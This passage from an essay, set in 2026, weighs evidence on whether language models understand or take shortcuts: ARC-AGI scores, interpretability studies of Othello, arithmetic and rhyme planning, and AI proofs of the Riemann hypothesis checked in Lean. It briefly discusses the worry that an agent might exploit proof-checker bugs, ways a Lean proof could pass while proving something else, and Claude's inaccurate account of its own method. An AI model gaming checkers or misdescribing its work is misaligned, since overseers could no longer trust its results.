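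The collapse was mainly in the models' ability to carry out a long procedure in one go without checking it. Most people would also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves, and we would not conclude that they did not understand the puzzle. Testing the claim about method required models to discover the rules for themselves, and by 2026 the leading test of this kind was ARC-AGI.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

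François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the first version in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence. He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Deep Blue had a great deal of skill and could not have learned checkers. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

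intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is harder the more the test cases differ from anything the system has met. Suppose two programs each start with 90 units of prior knowledge and reach the same skill at the same game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 10,000. The divisor is prior knowledge plus practice, which is 100 for the first program and 10,090 for the second, so the first is about 100 times as intelligent on this task.

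Under this definition, a narrow system needs a lot of new data or programming for each new skill, so the claim about scope is measurable in principle. In practice, nobody knows how to measure the experience of an LLM trained on much of the internet. A proponent can also object that the formula penalizes knowledge. A surgeon may learn a new operation in a day because she has practiced for 20 years, and her patients will care about how quickly she can learn it.

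Chollet designed his test to avoid the counting problem by using puzzles that need very little knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rules involve only objects, small numbers, simple geometry and other ideas that Chollet believed people are born with or learn very early. He kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train a program on their answers.

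### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

For years, low scores on the puzzles supported the skeptics. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far better model, solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 87.5%, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, which the rules allowed.

A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the secret puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

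ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at other things.

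OpenAI suspected the test's software. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company explained that its model did much better if it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, and with these settings GPT-5.6 completed all six. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the organizers' own tests of later models support it:

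| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 81.2%, with the standard software, which is the same for every company's models. Much of the failure in July was therefore like that of a player who couldn't remember why he made his last move. But the software doesn't explain everything, since scores with the standard version also rose from under 1% to over 80% in about seven months.

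Stored answers can't explain these results, because the games in the final test are secret. Developers could still have trained their models on many similar games, which would count as experience in Chollet's formula. The models also learn quickly within a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used its own shorthand to plan with them.

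A top-ranked competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), worked in a similar way. Its agents, built on an open LLM, tried a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then recorded which guesses they had confirmed or ruled out. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. This is hard to call a shortcut, because the games were meant to require finding out the rules by experiment. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices by people, so a skeptic can still credit some of the intelligence to the engineers.

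The scores are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't cope with unfamiliar problems, but they don't show that the models have general intelligence. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and small turn-based games are a narrow sample of those skills.

The organizers have replaced each test after models began to beat it. When o3 succeeded in 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Because he had named this criterion in advance, ARC-AGI-3 was a fair application of it, even though replacing the tests looks like the AI effect. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not be, because Faisal reports that it will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. If most people can't do that either,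 a model's failure will not show that it lacks ordinary human intelligence.

### Mitchell's proposals for better tests

Mitchell thinks that researchers should improve their methods before they write harder tests. On a podcast from Quanta Magazine in August 2026, she presented six principles borrowed from psychologists who study babies and animals, which her essay explains in detail:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in the system.
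2. Look for other ways in which it could have succeeded, and run control experiments to rule them out.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Investigate how it gets its answers.
5. Distinguish what it is able to do from what it manages to do on a particular test.
6. Analyze its errors, and publish negative results.

Her own group applied several of these to a simpler version of Chollet's puzzles. They asked o3 and two other reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grid was correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each color, and some of their rules used the values of the digits, which have nothing to do with the puzzle. Here a score based on the grids alone would overstate how well the models had grasped the intended rule. When the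 models received pictures instead, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong, for example because they had misjudged its size.

Several rules can fit the same few examples, so a model that finds a rule the designer didn't intend isn't necessarily mistaken. But some of the models' rules did not fit the examples at all. A model that uses an unintended rule is also likely to fail on a new puzzle where that rule and the intended one give different answers. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) builds on this idea with a test that checks five different uses of each rule, including writing it as a working program. Someone who has grasped a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid.

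Mitchell's third and fifth principles can conflict, as a dispute about analogies shows. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? Most people say *pqrt*. GPT-3 did well on such problems. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. GPT models did much worse on these versions, while people did about as well as before. Taylor Webb and two colleagues, who had reported GPT-3's original success, replied that the new versions also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 run code to do the counting, it solved the problems. Changing the alphabet had removed a familiar cue but had also made the task harder in another way.

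Mitchell thinks science should work through such exchanges. She describes a 2007 study in which babies watched puppets and preferred the one that had helped another puppet up a hill. In 2012 other researchers found that the babies might have liked the way the climbing puppet bounced at the top. The original researchers responded with new experiments, and in 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Babies stayed the same over those 17 years, but AI companies replace their models within months, and Mitchell complains that people use this to dismiss careful negative results. A result about BERT or o3 remains true of that model, but anyone who uses it to argue that LLMs in general rely on shortcuts has to repeat the test on current models.

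## What is found inside trained networks

Mitchell's fourth principle was to investigate how a system gets its answers. Behavioral tests do this indirectly, by changing the questions. Researchers can also look inside a network, because a computer can record every number the network calculates. These numbers are hard to interpret because there are billions of them and none has a label.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

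As a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network trained on lists of chess moves keeps track of whether the white queen is still on the board. She feeds it thousands of games, records the activations, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the queen is there. If the probe also succeeds on new games, the activations contain information about the queen.

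This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the activations also contain information about the moves, and a powerful probe might compute from them what happened to the queen. The network might also contain information that it never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict what the model will print many steps later, even though the model isn't planning.

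Researchers therefore also change the activations until the probe no longer detects the queen, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether it predicts moves that make sense without a queen. If it does, the network was using that information. Pfungst used the same logic in his experiments on Clever Hans, but he could change only what the horse saw.

### A board learned from lists of moves

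In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, as arbitrary symbols, without the rules or a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorizing whole games cannot explain its accuracy.

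They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% on an untrained network, which suggests that its accuracy came partly from what the trained network had learned. Finally, they changed the activations to flip a single disc and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. The intervention worked even on positions that can't occur in a legal game, so the network can't have been recalling those boards from training.

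*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Li's experiment to playing a board game while an unseen onlooker calls out legal moves. You then find that the onlooker has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. Li's intervention is like swapping one seed for the other kind and hearing the calls change.

Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues had needed a more powerful kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe can do very little calculating of its own, because it only adds up weighted activations. A follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely removed this doubt. It found that linear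 probes worked well once they classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white. These categories make sense because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

Researchers often call this internal board a world model, and others have found similar boards in networks trained on chess. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that the term here means only a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state. LeCun wants a world model that also predicts the results of possible actions.

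The Othello result counts against the idea that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can learn nothing but which symbols tend to go together. It doesn't show that the network connects the 64 squares with anything outside the game, just as a person can draw an accurate map from a table of distances without knowing which dot is Paris.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is not enough to show that a network keeps track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, in which players may use any column that isn't full. A program that picked columns at random, with no record of the game, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

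Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from the network's internal state. Their stricter test used pairs of taxis that had reached the same corner by different routes and were heading to the same address. The same onward routes are open to both taxis, so the test measured whether a network treated them alike. The shortest-route network scored only 0.10 out of 1, while a network trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's directions, it included streets that ran east although they were labeled northwest, and others that would have needed flyovers.

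The researchers then forced the networks to take detours. When 10% of turns were random, the shortest-route network completed only 8% of its trips. The wandering network still completed 97% when half of its turns were random, despite its incoherent map. An incoherent map is therefore a sign that a network may be fragile, but not a measure of how fragile it is. Similarly, Li's Othello network trained on random games passed the strict test and coped with unexpected moves, while the one trained on championship games failed. Expert games and shortest routes probably cover too few situations for a network to learn the rest.

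A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned to planets. Kepler could predict orbits because he had found that they are ellipses. Newton explained them with a law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions for each sample of solar systems. The formulas were nonsense and differed between samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

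Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the network's design, so it may be weaker evidence for the claim about method than it seems. The 2025 team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network each interval as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from data which intervals were neighbors. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise during training. A linear probe could then read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from a network that had access to the last 100 positions. When they limited a network to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's laws require, a probe could read the force almost perfectly instead.

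They relied on probes and simpler data, so they haven't shown that the networks used these quantities. Still, their result casts doubt on the idea that such networks can't learn physical laws. The network in which they found ellipses also made better long-range predictions than the one in which they found forces. Fitting an ellipse is a good way to predict an orbit, and it is a shortcut only if the task was meant to require a theory of gravity.

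### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network does addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

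The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On the simplest circle, each number is a step of about 3.19°, so 70 is at 223.0° and 60 is at 191.2°. Together they make 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, which it combines using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

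For 70 and 60 this gives (−0.731)(−0.981) − (−0.682)(−0.193) = 0.585, the cosine of 54.2°. The network then calculates the cosine of the angle between this result and each possible answer. This cosine is 1 for the correct answer, 17, and lower for every other number.

On this simple circle, however, 18 would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to tell the two apart reliably. The network instead uses five circles on which the steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The correct answer scores 1 on each, for a total of 5, while 18 totals about −2 if the circles count equally.

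Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network's computation. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They also found that the rotation method developed gradually while the network still depended on memorized answers. The jump in accuracy came when training removed those answers.

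Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network, and its method works for pairs that were not in its training data. The claim about method is false for this network. But the network had only one layer and one task, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

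Researchers can also miss a tidy method by using the wrong tools. Networks trained to multiply on such a clock had seemed to use a much messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the networks multiply by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had looked for patterns suited to adding the original numbers, not their exponents.

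### Arithmetic in language models

LLMs learn arithmetic from whatever sums appear in their training text, and the methods they learn are less elegant. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four LLMs, mainly Llama3-8B. To find the units that mattered for the answer, they replaced the activations of one part of a model at a time with those from a different problem.

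Nikankin and colleagues gave the example of 226 − 68 = 158. One unit is active whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each unit makes 158 only slightly more likely, but together they usually make it the most likely answer. They called this a "bag of heuristics" and could classify 91% of the most important units as heuristics of this kind. Disabling all the units for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%.

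Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models neither memorize the sums nor follow a reliable algorithm. This supports the claim about method, since a child who used such rules would not have learned subtraction. They acknowledge, however, that these models read numbers such as 226 as single symbols, while the method children learn requires separate digits. A model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something different.

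The following year, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a more organized mixture in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of 30 million components, called features. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 6. The researchers traced which features affected which others, then checked their conclusions by intervening in the original model. The method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, so their examples show what can happen in the model without establishing what usually happens.

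Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum as near 92 from the approximate sizes of the numbers. The other used only the last digits, and its features responded to a 6 plus a 9 by promoting numbers that end in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The second route relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, but people and Levesque's Book B rely on one too.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside written sums, just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. If the model had memorized the reference, its prediction would not have changed in this way. The model was applying the same small procedure in very different settings. This is evidence of generalization, even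 if the procedure is only part of an algorithm.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do, but the researchers found no sign of this in its calculation. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned separately how to add. Its explanation is therefore not evidence that it used the school method, but the mistake doesn't show that it can't add, since people are also often wrong about how they get their answers.

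### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Some skeptics infer that LLMs can't plan because they write one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance rather than improvising until the last word.

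When the researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they activated the features for a different word, such as "green", it often wrote a new line that ended naturally with that word. In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the word they had chosen 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude sometimes chooses the rhyme first and then writes a line that leads to it, although the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

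Work on other models has confirmed that such planning exists, but suggests it is much less general. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, and in the largest of each a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when generating the rhyming word. Probes alone would have wrongly suggested that all the models planned the rhyme.

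Earlier studies had also found differences between model families. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of rhyme planning at the line break in the older Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, but that larger ones were better at simpler planning. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it names the occupation. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. When the researchers disabled its features for "accountant", "an" became less likely.

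Thinking ahead can help a model predict the next word, so "it only predicts the next word" is a poor argument that a model can't plan. But evidence that one model plans doesn't show that all models do.

### Tricks and general procedures in one network

A network can use both a trick and a general procedure to produce the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is reasoning in two steps, but the researchers also found a shortcut leading straight from Dallas to Austin, and both contributed to the answer.

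The claim about method is therefore too crude when applied to a whole network. Researchers can more usefully ask which mechanism determines a given answer and over what range of inputs it works. For example, they could disable the shortcut from Dallas and see whether the model still answers "Austin". If it does, the model didn't need the shortcut for that answer.

A general procedure may also consist of rules of thumb. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the Othello network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. In a 2024 analysis that Nikankin and colleagues cite, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others concluded that it does this with many separate heuristics. If the rules together give the right result in every position that can arise, it matters little to whether the procedure is general that each rule covers only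 a few positions. Llama's arithmetic was less reliable. When it made mistakes, many of its rules applied to the problem, but their combined effect seems to have been too weak to produce the right number.

Minsky expected understanding to consist of many small methods like these, and the studies fit his account of how answers arise. Whether such a collection understands anything depends on what "understand" means. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies an account of understanding based on internal models to the Othello network. Searle would answer that the internal board is only more symbols. No probe or intervention could prove him wrong, because he never denied that a program could contain such structures.

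## Open mathematical problems solved by AI, and how skeptics responded

Researchers usually test AI systems on questions with known answers, so a skeptic can suspect that those answers, or very similar ones, were in the training data. Unsolved mathematical problems remove most of this doubt because they have no known solution for a model to retrieve. An obscure paper might contain a forgotten solution to a little-known problem, but this is unlikely for a problem that mathematicians have worked on for generations. In 2026, AI systems solved several of these long-standing problems.

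### From May to November 2026

The first was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns the maximum number of pairs, among *n* points on a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM had disproved the conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time an LLM resolved a somewhat famous problem.

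In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture was that whenever a system of polynomials passes a certain test from calculus, another system of polynomials can reverse it. A counterexample is easy to check, because one only has to confirm that the polynomials pass the test and turn two different inputs into the same output.

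On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. The solution showed that they can. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. In October OpenAI released several hundred more results at once. Williams counts 706, while Quanta Magazine counted 377, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026).

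Then, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem and the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every *x* from 2 to a million predicts about 78,630 primes. There are actually 78,498, so the prediction is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that for the primes up to *n* the error never gets much larger than √*n*, which here is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

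ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every *s* at which the function is zero should have a real part of exactly 1/2.

In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Scott Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by late October AI had proved that the real part of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros is never more than 3/8 away from 1/2. For *n* = 10²⁴, ignoring some slowly growing factors, that allows an error of about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

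### What a Lean check establishes

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, but no paper. To use Lean, an author writes the theorem, all the definitions and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps.

A proof can pass this check without proving what its author says it does. If someone defined "prime" to mean "even", a valid proof about "primes" would actually be about even numbers. An author could also declare the theorem itself an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. On November 21, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered those questions and certified the proof. The paper is by the Lean community and the community of Mathlib, the shared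 library of mathematics written in Lean.

1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
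4. **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also listed every axiom the main theorems depend on. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports only Lean's three standard axioms.

The fourth question had become urgent during the year. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models got very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). He has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He had also just written a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and it was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

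The Lean check doesn't show why the hypothesis is true or how anyone found the proof, and it doesn't cover any accompanying text. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result doesn't match the written one. The theorem is proved, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to find mistakes in the written argument.

These results refute one version of the claim about method, that LLMs only retrieve stored answers. They also rule out most of the shortcuts that controlled tests have exposed. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so guessing that was easy, but guessing could not have produced 17 million lines of checked steps.

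### Who found the proof?

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to the claim that AI alone had solved the problem. He thought current AI could not have done it without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

Alpöge did choose the approach. His own timeline, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarizes, runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. He started from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had found a new proof of a version of the hypothesis for curves. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If it is zero *m* times over at each of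 *N* points, then

*N* × *m* ≤ *D*

so a polynomial of degree 1,000 with tenfold zeros can have at most 100 of them. The more often each zero repeats, the tighter the limit on the number of points. To confirm that a zero repeats, one differentiates. For example, *x*² is zero at *x* = 0, and so is its derivative, 2*x*. But nobody can differentiate whole numbers, so the method had no obvious equivalent for primes.

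Alpöge had a simplified case in which a substitute worked, and he steered the work toward a similar situation for the real problem. In the simplified case, the substitute was a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or a million lifts if *X* is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

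Alpöge has also said that he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof depends on, so his guidance can't have supplied everything. Clever Hans needed facial cues from questioners who knew the answer. Alpöge gave much more guidance than that, but neither he nor anyone else already knew the answer.

Marcus added that if general intelligence had arrived, Claude would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. That would be a good argument if the task were routine, but no mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone in 167 years, and we don't conclude from that that mathematicians lack general intelligence.

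OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself. According to Torres's summary of Quanta's account, most came from a single prompt. A person still chose and stated the problem, but nobody steered the model away from a bad approach halfway through. But a list of successes leaves out the failures, so the models may have solved only the problems that happened to suit them.

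Skeptics can't object that the Riemann hypothesis was selected after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, pointed out that people had named it in advance as the problem to watch more often than any other (quoted by Mowshowitz). To dismiss both the Riemann proof and the October results, a skeptic has to use two different objections, that an expert guided the proof and that somebody selected the October results after the fact.

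### Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus's second argument was that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which took hundreds if not thousands of people several years to build. He is right that neither is of much use in medicine or business. But Mathlib's two million lines did not contain most of what the proof needed. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code relies directly only on Mathlib, so its 17 million new lines had to prove whatever else it needed.

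He also compared the result to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which he called "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way". Neither half of that description fits Claude well. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude models to write software and summarize documents. Brute force can't produce a proof this long, because even with only two choices at each line, there would be 2 to the power of 17 million possible proofs, a number with more than five million digits. Claude must have been very selective about which steps to try.

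The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made the same comparison in September, when he called the Navier-Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Scientific American took him to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. Marcus meant that people had expected Deep Blue to change the world and it didn't.

Marcus's best argument is that mathematicians can use Lean to check exactly whether a proof is right, while few other fields have a comparable tool. He says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and they have. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same distinction, expecting the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", but the two differ on how much that includes. Programmers can test software, and biologists can test ideas with experiments, though slowly, but nobody has a quick test for whether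 a business plan is good.

The 2026 results in geometry, algebra, the theory of fluids and number theory refute the strong form of the claim about scope, that LLMs can't do original work in a demanding field. They don't refute the narrower prediction that LLMs will do worse where nothing can check their answers. Williams considers the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

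Marcus also wrote that the proof was "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages and that, as far as he had heard, it contained no new techniques. The page count came from Alpöge's announcement, but the day after Marcus's article, Alpöge said on X that the figure had been a "joke". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still hardly elegant. But on November 25 a version with 76,000 lines of Lean appeared, less than half a percent of the original's length, and it passed the checks in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The original was evidently so long because it was produced in haste, not because the argument required it. Two days was also too soon for anyone to say that the proof contained no new techniques.

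### "An empty triumph"

After the Navier-Stokes announcement, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *After Math* (2026) that even a correct machine proof may not solve a mathematical problem. They distinguish two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. In the intelligible sense, it also consists of ideas that people can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. In their view, OpenAI had therefore given an answer but not a solution, like the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

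De Toffoli and Duede applied this to the new proof in November, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

They are right that mathematicians want more than to learn whether a statement is true. The Navier-Stokes problem has little practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their calculations work. Its value was in the ideas people expected to need to solve it. The mathematician Terence Tao warned on September 3 that an AI solution might end the problem's usefulness without producing those ideas (Tao (2026)).

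But a proof that nobody has understood yet may still be understandable. By November 22 Rubinstein had used three AI systems to write a 265-page working guide to the proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory but doesn't prove them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and outlines it in three steps. The first uses the theta lifts to limit the size of certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would break this limit. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros with a real part below 1/2. This work took only days, though it is still far from a full understanding of the proof.

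A proof can also be intelligible without being correct. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a gap in a readable proof is at least as serious as unreadability, so their standard can count against proofs by humans as well as proofs by AI.

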